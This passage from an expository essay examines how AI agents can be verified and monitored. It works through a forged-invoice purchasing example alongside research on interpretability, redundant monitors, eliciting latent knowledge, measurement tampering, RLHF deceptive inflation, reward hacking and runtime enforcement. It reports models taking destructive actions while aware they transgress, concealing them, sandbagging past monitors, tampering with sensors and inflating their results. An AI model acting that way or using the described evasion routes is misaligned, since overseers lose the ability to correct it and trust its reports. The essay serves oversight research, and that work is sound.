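Developers now use interpretability on models too large for proofs of this kind. Anthropic's June 2026 system card, which describes the abilities and safety tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user asked for. According to the card, interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, similarly reports that features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during such episodes.

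In these cases, behaviour revealed the problem and interpretability helped explain it. This is like the supervisor finding "forged" in the activations of an agent that has just paid a forgery. Such a finding is useful evidence that the model wasn't simply confused, if the researchers labelled the features correctly.

Interpretability can also make behavioural tests more informative. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes audits in which Anthropic inhibited the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. This could make the model less likely to recognise a test, even when the test contains signs that the testers overlooked, but it may miss recognition that the model represents in some other way.

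Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool for finding representations like these. Their Jacobian lens lists the words that a model's activations dispose it to say, either now or later. A small change to an activation *h* in one layer causes changes in the final layer, and a table of numbers called a Jacobian records how large they are. The researchers averaged these tables over a thousand prompts to get a table *J* for each layer. They then calculate:

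lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*))

Here *W* is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each word or piece of a word. The function "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging picks out concepts the model is generally ready to express, even if it doesn't express them in its current answer.

During alignment evaluations, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "panic" when the model's output gave no explicit sign of them. It sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised a test. When the researchers removed those representations, previously hidden malicious behaviour sometimes appeared. In two models with planted flaws, the lens also showed words related to the flaws. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to appease the biases of reward models, and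 "secretly" and "trick" in one prone to writing malicious code.

These results show that the lens can find concealed recognition of a test, but finding none would be much weaker evidence that the model had not recognized one. The lens lists only single words or pieces of words, its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, and most of the model's features lie outside the part it describes. The paper on the lens describes it as approximate and incomplete. Reading only the highest-scoring words loses more information. The full set of scores may preserve most of what is in an activation, but two activations with the same top ten words can still differ.

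The essay *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness and that most of its evaluators come from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It claims that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but not that the model is unsafe. In September 2026, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the recent disclosure of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had increased its uncertainty.

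### Nanda's case against relying on it

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who helped to found mechanistic interpretability, is one of the best-known sceptics about using interpretability as a guarantee. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that current lines of research won't produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, with interpretability or otherwise. According to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

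The difficulty of proving a negative is central to Nanda's argument. Researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis about a model, but he thinks it would be incredibly hard to prove rigorously that the model has no mechanism for deception. "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" he asks. Corollary 16 formalizes the same worry for a single probe. Using many probes would reduce the number of distinctions that they all miss, but researchers would still need to show that none of the remaining distinctions were important.

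Compact proofs offer a possible answer, because they account for everything in the network, including the parts that nobody has explained. But the published examples are much too small to show whether the approach would work for a language model. Nanda's claim is also about highly reliable methods for superintelligent systems. It doesn't rule out a useful check on a purchasing agent, especially if the company is looking for one particular flaw.

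He regards interpretability as one layer of defence worth keeping, alongside behavioural methods that aren't highly reliable either. A commenter on his post replied that interpretability could still help check whether a model's written reasoning matches its actual reasoning, and detect secret communication between AI systems. Another suggested that it might help convince other people that a system is deceptive, though they doubted this would work without evidence from behaviour. Persuasion matters because someone may know that a model is dangerous and still need to convince a company to stop using it.

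An earlier essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argues that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. The *AuditBench* results partly support this, since prompting tools did best there. The sandbagging game is evidence against it, because the probes detected Cedar when transcripts and prompts had failed. An auditor who can't predict whether interpretability or other methods will fail on a particular model has a good reason to use both.

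That reason is weaker if the model can influence both kinds of evidence. Mahran treats a probe as a separate channel only to the extent that the model can't shape the activations the probe reads, but training can shape them. Taylor and colleagues barred the team that built the models from training them against internal detectors, because earlier work had shown that such training can hide what the detectors look for. A developer who penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception may therefore get a model that deceives less, or one whose deception the probe no longer detects. To find out which, the developer needs other evidence, such as a probe not used in the training.

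## What richer observations add

A probe gives the supervisor evidence from inside the purchasing agent, but she can also collect more from outside it. Suppose the company starts keeping goods-received records, in which a warehouse clerk notes every delivery. If the agent pays $1,200 for paper and no paper arrives, the supervisor has a reason to suspect a forged invoice, which her ledger alone could not give her.

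### When another monitor helps

Suppose she also asks for the company's bank statement, which lists only the payee's name and the amount. For four payments, her three records show the following:

| Invoice the agent paid | Ledger | Bank statement | Goods-received record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, for paper | Paper supplier, $1,200 | Paper supplier, $1,200 | Paper delivered |
| Forged, for paper | Paper supplier, $1,200 | Paper supplier, $1,200 | Nothing |
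| Genuine, for cleaning | Cleaning company, $800 | Cleaning company, $800 | Nothing |
| Forged, for cleaning | Cleaning company, $800 | Cleaning company, $800 | Nothing |

The ledger sorts these payments into two cells, each with one genuine and one forged invoice. The bank statement sorts them into the same two cells, so adding it doesn't separate the genuine invoices from the forged ones. The goods-received record separates the two invoices for paper but not the two for cleaning, because cleaners deliver nothing to the warehouse even when their invoice is genuine.

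Mahran states the general rule as Proposition 21. Several monitors together distinguish two cases if at least one of them does, so a new monitor adds to what they can distinguish exactly when it distinguishes two cases that none of the others can. The goods-received record is coarse on its own, since it gives the same reading for three of the four payments, but it still adds more than the bank statement does.

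Some records are useful only in combination. Suppose a company always orders 10 or 20 boxes, and an invoice is acceptable if it charges for the number ordered. Neither the order nor the invoice is enough on its own to tell whether the invoice is acceptable, but the two together are.

A new monitor lets a sound verifier certify more cases only if it splits a mixed cell so that at least one part contains only acceptable cases. For example, recording payment dates separates Monday's invoices from Thursday's, but if each day has genuine and forged invoices that otherwise look alike, both new cells are still mixed and the verifier can't certify any more invoices than before.

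A redundant monitor can still be worth having when readings contain errors, because the proposition assumes that every reading is exact. If a clerk mistypes one ledger entry in a hundred, the bank statement will expose most of those mistakes.

The goods-received record doesn't always show whether an invoice is forged. A delivery missing from it may only be late, and a forger may send an invoice for paper that the real supplier did deliver. If the company matches each delivery to one payment, the forgery appears as a second payment for the same paper, although the record doesn't show which invoice was forged. For a cleaning invoice, the supervisor could ask the office manager whether anyone came.

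A second reviewer can help in the same way as a second record. Mahran gives an example of a judge who reads only final answers, then adds an observer who reads only the reasoning. Together they can distinguish all twenty solutions, but a model that fails their stricter test may still be hiding an ability or lacking it.

The observations may be missing only a few bits of information. Suppose ten situations look alike and each needs a different action. Heng proves that with a hint of *b* bits, each the answer to a yes-or-no question, the best guaranteed chance of acting correctly is at most 1/⌈10/2ᵇ⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is one in ten with no hint, one in five with one bit and one in two with three. Four well-chosen bits are enough for certainty. Even a very long log doesn't improve the chance if it doesn't help tell the situations apart.

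### When the system writes some of the evidence

So far the supervisor could trust her records. Now suppose the purchasing agent keeps the ledger, which has a new column for whether the agent telephoned the supplier before paying. If the agent pays $1,200 but enters $900, the supervisor can find the discrepancy by checking the bank statement, which added nothing while the ledger was reliable. But if the agent enters a telephone call that it never made, she has no other record that contradicts the entry.

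Mahran's Proposition 23, the redundancy bound, describes exactly what a system can hide in this way. Let *s* be what actually happened and *s′* a different situation that the agent wants the supervisor to believe in. If the agent controls one channel and she checks all the channels against one another, it can make her conclude *s′* exactly when:

- every channel it doesn't control gives the same reading for *s* and *s′*; and
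- the channel it controls gives different readings for them.

The proof is short. The other channels show their true readings for *s*, so she can accept *s′* only if it would have produced those readings too. She could then have noticed her mistake only if the controlled channel separates the two situations. Conversely, if both conditions hold, the agent can write what the ledger would have shown in *s′*, and all the readings will be consistent with *s′*. The agent can therefore hide only the distinctions that every other channel misses. For example, if the company obtains call records from its telephone provider, the agent can no longer invent a call.

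The bound requires the supervisor to check that the channels agree. If she reads the ledger but never opens the bank statement, the agent can enter any amount. The bound also requires the other channels to stay accurate whatever the agent does. If the agent can persuade the warehouse clerk to record a delivery that never came, the goods-received record no longer protects her. A second AI system that watches the agent is no longer an independent channel if the two collude.

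In practice, records also disagree when none of them is false. If payments take two days to appear on the bank statement, the supervisor has to tolerate some mismatches, and a false entry can pass as one of them. A failed check shows that the records disagree, but it may not show which one is false.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a monitor can compare the two, although the model controls both. Mahran discusses an experiment by Li and colleagues (2025), who told models to underperform on tests while a monitor looked for answers that didn't match the reasoning. The monitor approved 2–6% of successful attempts to underperform when the models didn't know about it and 16–36% when they did. It still caught most of them, and most models became worse at underperforming when they also tried to hide it. Mahran suggests that this is because the reasoning and the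 answer come from one computation, so altering the reasoning may disturb the answer. Comparing them is therefore useful, but a log that the model can't write is better protection.

### The diamond and the cameras

A capable system might be able to influence every record at once. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), using a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault. As *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* describes it, an AI system operates a complex set of controls that can spring traps and stop a robber, and its owners watch through cameras.

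Suppose cameras monitor a diamond. A model predicts what they will show after any sequence of actions, and a planning program chooses the actions whose predicted video looks best. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others tamper with the cameras so that the video still shows a diamond after a robber has taken it. LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that the model may have information about the tampering that isn't visible on camera. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the model to report such information.

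A model trained on questions that people can already answer could learn to report what its own information implies, or it could learn to predict what a person watching the cameras would believe. The two methods give the same answers whenever that person is right, so the training data can't separate them. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* concludes that such training doesn't favor telling the truth over matching the person's beliefs.

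More cameras help up to a point. A camera on the back wall might reveal a screen that someone has put in front of the first camera. The second camera also improves the training data, because people who watch both answer more accurately. But the model could then learn to predict what a person with two cameras would believe, and the planning program might find actions that make both cameras show a false scene.

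A good fake may look like a diamond even on ten cameras. A heat probe can tell diamond from glass, because diamond conducts heat far better. Moissanite, another gemstone, conducts heat well enough to pass as diamond on many such probes, so the owners would need another test to rule it out.

Owners who only want to keep their diamond may not need to rule out every fake. If tampering means defeating the cameras, the heat probe and a jeweller who visits every week, guarding the diamond may be easier. This is a reasonable argument for more sensors, but it depends on what the system can do, and tampering may be easy for a later system. ARC is looking for a method that works in the worst case, and describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

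ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to distinguish predictions that the diamond will stay from predictions that someone will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. Usually the cameras show a diamond because there is one. If the model predicts the same picture for an unusual reason, its internal calculation may also be unusual, and a detector could flag it without labelled examples of tampering.

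This would fail if the model used one calculation for both cases, as a test for prime numbers can. If *n* is prime, *aⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*, for every whole number *a*. The number 561 also passes this test for every *a*, although it equals 3 × 11 × 17. A program that knows only this test treats 561 as it treats a prime, so no one can get it to report a difference it never calculated. Trying more values of *a*, which is like adding more cameras, doesn't help. A different test does. If *n* is prime, 1 and *n* − 1 are the only positive whole numbers below *n* whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*, but 67² also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. Nobody knows whether large predictive models have important blind spots of this kind, and ELK remains an open problem.

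### Testing detectors of tampering

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied parts of the problem experimentally in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They built four text datasets in which several measurements are supposed to show whether something happened. A language model learns to predict the measurements, and a detector then has to separate real successes from tampering among the cases where every measurement is positive. The paper's methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but didn't reach the best possible performance.

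Mallen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes could often still recover the right answer from the activations. An anomaly detector ranked a random untruthful case as more unusual than a random truthful one 95% of the time.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston and colleagues tested many detectors on such models. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks. An owner who doesn't know what form tampering will take therefore can't tell in advance which detector to use.

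When tampering is rare, the detector must be even more accurate. Suppose one case in 1,000 involves tampering, and a detector flags 95% of those cases and 5% of honest ones. It will raise about 50 false alarms for each real case it catches. That may be acceptable if a person can check each alarm by opening the vault, but not if the video is the only evidence.

### Feedback from people who see only part of the work

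People who train AI systems can be misled by partial evidence in the same way. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on people's judgements of which of two results is better. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an AI agent that installs software by typing commands. If the installation fails and the agent hides the error message, the person judging the results sees a log with no errors and may prefer it to one that shows the failure.

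The paper gives conditions under which such training provably produces "deceptive inflation", in which a system makes its work look better than it is, or "overjustification", in which it sacrifices real performance to make a good impression. Either can happen even when the people giving feedback are honest and sensible.

In the paper's model, a person who sees an observation forms a belief about what happened and judges the observation by the average value of the possibilities. Suppose paying a genuine invoice is worth 10, paying a forged one is worth −50, and refusing either is worth 0. The supervisor reads a ledger entry and thinks there is a 90% chance that the invoice was genuine. Her rating is:

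0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

If the developers treat this as the value of the payment itself, every payment earns 4, including the forged ones. An agent trained on these ratings does best by paying everything.

Her ratings don't determine the two values. They would also be 4 if a genuine payment were worth 9 and a forged one −41, or if both were worth 4. Any values *g* and *f* with 0.9*g* + 0.1*f* = 4 fit equally well.

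The developers can learn more about her values if they know what she believes. Suppose she is 99% sure that entries for a long-standing supplier are genuine, and rates them 9.4. That gives a second equation, 0.99*g* + 0.01*f* = 9.4, and the only solution to both is *g* = 10 and *f* = −50. This works because her values are the same for both suppliers but her beliefs about their entries differ. If she were 90% sure about every entry, the second equation would repeat the first.

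Lang and colleagues prove the general result. Let *B* be the table of probabilities the person assigns to each possibility after each observation, and let *D* be the difference between two ways of valuing those possibilities. If *BD* = 0, the difference averages to zero under the person's beliefs after every observation, so developers can't tell from any amount of feedback which valuation is right. Apart from adding a constant to every value, this is the only ambiguity that remains once the developers know *B*. Other assumptions about which valuations are possible can reduce it further.

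But the developers have to know her beliefs accurately. If she is only 95% sure about the long-standing supplier, she will rate those entries 7. Developers who assume she is 99% sure will calculate that a forged payment is worth −26, about half the true penalty. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes using the internal representations of AI models to mimic evaluators' beliefs, and describes this as a preliminary idea. Even with the right values, the developers still need evidence about which invoices were forged before they can apply the penalty during training.

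### When the score leaves something out

An agent may also neglect whatever nobody measures. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply a result from economics about employees who shift their effort towards the tasks their employer can measure. They assume that an AI agent has limited effort, that its behaviour responds to its evaluation, and that the evaluation covers only *K* of the *N* dimensions of its work's quality.

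They also assume a particular form for the agent's behaviour. Let *wᵢ* be how much people value dimension *i*, *rᵢ* how much the evaluation rewards it, and λ, between 0 and 1, how far the evaluation drives the agent. The agent divides its effort as if the value of each dimension were:

- λ*rᵢ* + (1 − λ)*wᵢ* if the evaluation covers it
- (1 − λ)*wᵢ* if the evaluation doesn't cover it

More effort always improves a dimension, but with diminishing returns. According to Proposition 1, the agent never gives an unmeasured dimension more effort than the ideal division would. If every dimension gets some effort in both the ideal division and the agent's, the agent gives the unmeasured dimensions strictly less than the ideal amount, and the overall result is worse.

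For example, suppose the purchasing agent has 100 seconds for each invoice. It can spend them on accurate entries, which the company scores, or on checking for forgery, which it doesn't. The two are equally valuable, so *w* = 1 for both, and the quality of each is the square root of the time spent on it. Suppose also that *r* = 1 for accuracy and λ = 0.5. The agent then acts as if accuracy were worth 1 and checking 0.5. Because of the square roots, it does best by these values when it divides its time in proportion to their squares, so it spends 80 seconds on accuracy and 20 on checking, when the ideal is 50 on each.

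The total value falls 5%, from about 14.1 to 13.4. If λ is 0.9, the agent spends about one second checking, and the total value falls 23%.

If the company also starts scoring the checks, with *r* = 1, the agent divides its time equally and the loss disappears. If the company gives the checks too much weight, with *r* = 3, the agent spends 80 seconds on checking and 20 on accuracy, and the loss is as large as before. A new measurement therefore has to cover the right thing and have the right weight.

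The proof of the proposition misses an exception. The loss can be zero if the ideal agent would spend no time on the unmeasured dimension, because neglecting it is then correct. The number of dimensions in the score also matters less than Wang and Huang suggest. Even a single score would lead this agent to the ideal division if it weighted accuracy and checking equally. The evaluation causes a loss when it leaves out something important or weights it wrongly.

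Wang and Huang argue that agents with more tools are harder to evaluate, because tools interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 100 tools form 4,950. If a fixed share of these pairs each adds a new dimension to evaluate, and the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the proportion of dimensions covered falls towards zero. This doesn't establish their conclusion that reward hacking grows without bound, because the uncovered dimensions might matter very little. They also conjecture, without claiming a proof, that a sufficiently capable agent would put effort into making its own evaluation less effective.

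### Choosing what to record

A company can't record everything, so it has to decide which evidence is worth recording. Heng proves that finding the smallest set of fields that determines which actions are valid is NP-hard. The fields have to separate every pair of situations that allow different actions, and each field separates some of these pairs. Choosing the fewest fields that together separate all the pairs is the Set Cover problem, for which nobody knows a fast method that always works.

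A good enough set of fields is easier to find. Heng's refinement procedure looks for two situations that the current fields don't distinguish but that allow different actions. It adds the field that separates them with the fewest resources and repeats until no such pair is left. It then tries to remove fields, starting with the one that uses the most resources.

Suppose the purchasing agent starts with no information about whether an invoice is genuine:

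1. The procedure finds a genuine and a forged invoice for paper. It adds the goods-received record, which costs 1.
2. It finds a genuine and a forged invoice for cleaning. It adds a signature from the manager who ordered the work, which costs 3.
3. No such pair is left, so it tries to remove the signature. The two cleaning invoices become indistinguishable again, so it keeps it.
4. It tries to remove the goods-received record. If managers also sign for paper, the signature is enough, and the record can go.

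If the list of situations is finite and the search for pairs is exact, the procedure always stops. It finds a sufficient set if the available fields contain one, though not always the one that requires the fewest resources.

Heng tested this in a simulation of 200 projects that shared purchasing budgets. Each project had about 12 possible fields, such as the amount spent and the approvals given, and its rules changed two or three times. The procedure accepted no invalid purchases and blocked no valid ones that sharing every field would have allowed. Sharing the fields it selected cost 28% as much as sharing all of them, compared with 25.5% for the cheapest sufficient set.

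Keeping the original fields cost only 19.5%, but it failed once the rules changed. The program accepted 3,961 invalid purchases when it still used the old rules, and it blocked 2,618 valid ones when it used the new rules with the old fields. A new rule can require information that nobody needed to record before.

No AI models took part, and the simulation was small enough for a program to check every listed situation, so the absence of errors was guaranteed and is less informative than the cost. In 50 of the projects, Heng also added a purchasing freeze that none of the fields recorded, and each time the procedure reported "unresolved" instead of certifying its fields. It could do this only because the freeze was in its list of possible situations. If nobody at the company has thought to list forged signatures, the procedure will certify the manager's signature as sufficient.

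## What continuous monitoring adds

Many mistakes have consequences that appear later. A monitor is a verifier that keeps reading evidence while the system is in use, so it can pick up those consequences even when no one anticipated the mistake. Suppose a company didn't consider forged signatures when it chose its records, and its purchasing agent pays a forged invoice for paper. The ledger looks normal that evening, but sooner or later someone will ask where the paper is, and the company may then discover the forgery.

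Monitoring for longer adds evidence much as an extra record does. If the monitor retains its earlier observations, another day can split a cell (a set of cases it can't tell apart) but can't merge two cells. A split helps only if it separates acceptable cases from unacceptable ones.

### Never and eventually

The kind of property a monitor checks determines what it can conclude. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of runs. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at some identifiable point, after which no continuation of the run can satisfy the property. Formally, if a run σ is not in the property *P*, then for some number *i*, no run that begins with the first *i* states of σ is in *P*.

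"Never pay a forged invoice" is a safety property. Once the agent pays a forgery, nothing it does later can undo the violation. A monitor that detects the forgery can refute the property immediately, but it can't confirm the property while the agent keeps working, because the next payment might be a forgery. Some safety properties can be confirmed sooner, such as a rule that covers only the agent's first payment, which the monitor can confirm or refute after that payment.

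Alpern and Schneider define a liveness property as one that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, because some continuation would still satisfy it. An example is "pay every genuine invoice eventually". Even if an invoice has waited for three years, the agent might still pay it tomorrow. A monitor therefore can't refute this property, and it can't confirm it either if new invoices keep arriving.

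If the purchasing agent may leave an invoice waiting, its alignment property combines safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property *P*, let *S* contain every run that could, at each point, still go on to satisfy *P*. *S* is a safety property because a run is outside *S* only if satisfying *P* became impossible at some point. Let the liveness property *L* contain every run except those that are in *S* but not in *P*. The runs in both *S* and *L* are exactly those in *P*.

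*L* is a liveness property because every beginning of a run has a continuation in *L*. If some continuation satisfies *P*, that continuation is in *L*. If none does, every continuation is outside *S*, and so also in *L*.

A deadline turns the liveness part into a safety property. Suppose the agent has to pay every genuine invoice within 30 days. If one is still unpaid on day 31, the agent has broken the rule, and paying later can't undo that. A monitor can detect this violation, but the company has to decide how long a delay to allow.

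Even a complete record covers only one run. If the company retires the agent after a year and the monitor checked every invoice, the monitor can confirm that the agent paid no forgeries that year. Perfect alignment also depends on what the agent would have done with forgeries it never received.

### What a monitor can prevent

A read-only monitor can report a forged payment, while one that can block payments may prevent it. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch each step a system is about to take and stop the system before it breaks a rule. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. They have to decide from the steps so far, and no step in a run that breaks a liveness property would justify stopping it.

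Schneider's example is a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except provide the service, but it can't make the seller provide it, because the seller can stop. In the same way, a monitor can block every payment above $10,000 but can't make an idle purchasing agent pay a genuine invoice.

Within that limit, even a simple monitor can enforce a useful rule. Suppose the agent must not pay a supplier whose bank details have changed until someone has telephoned to confirm them. The monitor keeps a list of unconfirmed suppliers:

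1. When a supplier's bank details change, it adds the supplier to the list.
2. When a clerk confirms the new details, it removes the supplier.
3. When the agent is about to make a payment, it blocks the payment if the supplier is on the list.

The rule holds regardless of the agent's goals or intelligence, provided that the monitor detects every payment and can stop it, and that the agent cannot interfere with the monitor. Schneider makes similar assumptions and warns that they can be hard to meet. For example, a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way the system could send one. Similarly, if the agent has a company credit card that the monitor doesn't cover, it can use the card to pay an unconfirmed supplier.

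Some requirements depend on more than a single run. Schneider's example is a rule against information leaking from one part of a program to another. Whether it leaks depends partly on what the program would have done in other runs. The requirement that an agent treat test invoices like ordinary ones is of this kind. If the agent refuses a forgery with a supplier number beginning with 9, the monitor can't determine from that run what the agent would have done with a different number. That information may be unnecessary, though, if the monitor can recognise and block a forged payment when the agent attempts it.

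Not every safety property is enforceable either. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can block from actions that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. One of the paper's rules forbids any login for at least three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this by blocking the login. Another rule requires delivery within three time units of a request. A monitor can't enforce that, because it can't stop the clock from passing the limit. For the same reason, it can't enforce the company's 30-day deadline, though it can send a warning on day 25 and report on day 31 that the agent has missed the deadline.

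Basin and colleagues also require an enforcement mechanism to stop every run that breaks the rule and no run that complies. This is close to requiring a verifier to be sound and complete, so a monitor that has access only to the supplier and the amount can't meet this requirement for forged invoices, even with full control over the bank account.

### How long a fault can stay hidden

A monitor that can't detect a forgery at the moment of payment may still detect it later. Engineers have studied this problem in factories and other machinery since at least 1995, when Meera Sampath and colleagues defined diagnosability. A fault is diagnosable if an observer who sees only part of what happens can always be certain, within some fixed delay, that the fault has occurred.

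*Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis of Timed Systems* (2010) states that an observer can detect every fault within a time Δ exactly when no run that has continued for at least Δ after a fault leaves the same record as a fault-free run. *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010) states the opposite case, which is the mixed-cell condition with a time delay added. A fault is not diagnosable exactly when, for every delay Δ, some run that has continued for at least Δ after the fault leaves the same record as a fault-free run.

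Suppose the supervisor has the ledger, the goods-received record and any complaints from suppliers. Suppose also that genuine paper always arrives within 14 days of payment, and that a supplier complains about a missing payment only if the money went elsewhere. Three forgeries then stay hidden for very different lengths of time:

| Forged invoice that the agent pays | What happens afterwards | Delay before the supervisor can be certain |
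|---|---|---|
| For paper that nobody sent | No paper arrives | At most 14 days |
| A copy of a genuine paper invoice with the forger's bank account | The paper arrives, and the real supplier eventually complains | No fixed limit |
| For extra cleaning that never took place | Nothing | She never finds out |

The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* call the first two rows bounded and eventual diagnosability, and give an example of a system that has the second but not the first. After an error, that system's record may look normal for any number of steps before it changes permanently. The supervisor has the same problem with the copied invoice, because the supplier will eventually complain, but however long she has waited, silence could still mean that the agent paid the right account.

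The 14-day figure depends entirely on the assumption about deliveries. If a genuine delivery can be late by any amount, a missing one never proves that the invoice was forged. It can still be good evidence, since paper that is three months late is much less likely to exist than paper that is a day late. The supervisor must choose how long to wait, balancing the risk of false accusations against the risk of missed forgeries.

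If a system has finitely many states, one can work out in advance whether waiting will help detect faults. Suppose the system has *n* states, adds an entry to the record at every step, and can repeat any loop indefinitely. The test compares two copies of the system, one that has just had a fault and one that never has, and keeps only the pairs of runs whose entries match. The two copies have at most *n*² combinations of states. If their entries can match for more than *n*² steps after the fault, some combination has occurred twice, so the copies can repeat the steps in between and match indefinitely. Otherwise, the supervisor will know about every fault within about *n*² steps, which is about 400 steps for a system with 20 states.

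This calculation needs a correct model of both faulty and fault-free runs. Nobody has such a model for a large language model, but a company might have one for its own payment process, where many of the consequences appear.

Diagnosability also concerns faults that have happened. If the purchasing agent never receives a forged invoice, an agent that would pay one leaves the same record as an aligned agent. A long clean record can still support the same 3/*n* limit on the failure rate as random tests if the invoices are a fair sample and the supervisor would have noticed a failure.

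Monitoring has one clear advantage over tests. Its evidence comes from ordinary use, so it will include the failures of an agent that behaves well only in tests. An agent might instead behave well only when it detects monitoring, but if the monitor never stops, that good behaviour is what the company needs. The risk remains if some actions go unrecorded and the agent can tell which ones, because it could then misbehave in those.

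### Detection in time

A monitor prevents a harm only if it detects the problem and someone reacts before the harm becomes irreversible. Suppose an agent pays a forged invoice for paper, and the bank can return the payment for up to five days. If someone notices only after 14 days that the paper is missing, the bank can no longer return the money.

The monitor can still limit the total loss. Suppose the agent pays one forged $1,200 invoice for paper every day. After 14 payments, worth $16,800, the supervisor notices that no paper has arrived and stops the agent. The bank can return the last five payments, which leaves a loss of $10,800.

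A payment limit makes this bound more general. If a filter limits the agent to $10,000 a day, the company can lose at most $140,000 to forged invoices for goods before the first missing delivery exposes the problem. This guarantee holds even if the agent is misaligned, provided that the filter works, the 14-day assumption is correct and the supervisor reacts at once. It doesn't cover forged cleaning invoices, which may never be detected.

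The company could also prevent the loss altogether by paying for paper only after it arrives. The harmful step, payment, would then happen only once the evidence exists. Genuine suppliers would wait up to two weeks longer for their money, and some may refuse the terms.

Neither method helps much with harm done in a single step. If the agent could empty the company's account with one irreversible transfer, a monitor that detected it a minute later would be too late. The monitor has to recognise such actions as dangerous before they happen, or the company has to remove the agent's ability to take them.

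### Claims that no monitor is enough

The agent might also change while the monitor watches it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* represents self-modification as a rule Φ that turns each program *x* into its next version, Φ(*x*). Under some conditions on Φ, no algorithm can determine for every program whether its alignment status stays the same, meaning that *x* and Φ(*x*) are both aligned or both not aligned (Theorem 7).

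The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status. The theorem covers this property because the conditions on Φ guarantee that some programs have it and others lack it, and that the behaviour of *x* alone determines the behaviour of Φ(*x*).

The preprint then concludes that no algorithm can take a system already known to be safe and determine whether its next version will be safe. This doesn't follow, as the preprint's own example of a suitable Φ shows. In that example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the modification removes its answers for every input except 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" is always right. Theorem 7 still holds in this example, but only because no algorithm can decide whether the original program was safe. The conclusion is true for some other modifications,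 but one would have to prove it for the modification in question.

The preprint also claims that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. But suppose the purchasing agent rewrites its method of reading invoices every night, while every payment goes through the $10,000 block, which the agent can't alter. A single proof then covers the limit in every version, even if the agent's behaviour never stops changing. The preprint accepts that restricting how a system may modify itself can avoid the theorem, though the system loses some of its capacity to improve itself. For many companies this would be a small loss.

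Checking a new version takes time, and if that version starts work before the verifier finishes, the company is using an unchecked system. The preprint calls this period the uncertified window and proposes making the new version wait until it passes. Meanwhile, the company can keep paying invoices with the old version.

The preprint's strongest-sounding result is Theorem 9, "Faithful Evasion". At each stage *t*, a verifier observes a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, *O(t)*, and certifies the system if that behaviour is correct. The theorem states that some sequence of systems passes at every stage despite being misaligned throughout. The proof simply defines a system that is right on the inputs in *O(t)* and wrong on all others.

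This repeats the argument about finite tests for each version of the system. It assumes that the supervisor chooses the observed inputs in advance, so the system can fit them. If the supervisor instead picks ten inputs at random after the new version is final, a version that is wrong on half of all inputs has about a 0.1% chance of passing, but one that rarely fails would still usually pass.

The theorem also treats a monitor as a set of tests, but a monitor can observe the inputs that actually arrive. Suppose it checks every invoice the agent receives and can tell whether each is genuine. An agent that handles all of these invoices correctly but would mishandle any others is misaligned, yet it never pays a forgery because those other invoices never arrive. That may be enough for a company that wants to avoid fraud. The hard part is telling whether each invoice is genuine, which the theorem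 assumes is possible. The preprint acknowledges that the theorem can't establish whether any particular system will go wrong.

The preprint concludes that using one AI system to supervise another only moves the problem up a level, because an adequate supervisor must be general and self-modifying. But a supervisor doesn't have to change its own code to be able to run any computation, and ordinary programs don't change theirs. It may also have a much easier task than the system it supervises. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and blocking payments above $10,000 takes almost no intelligence.

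A weak supervisor is a problem for harder judgements. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no filter much faster than the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

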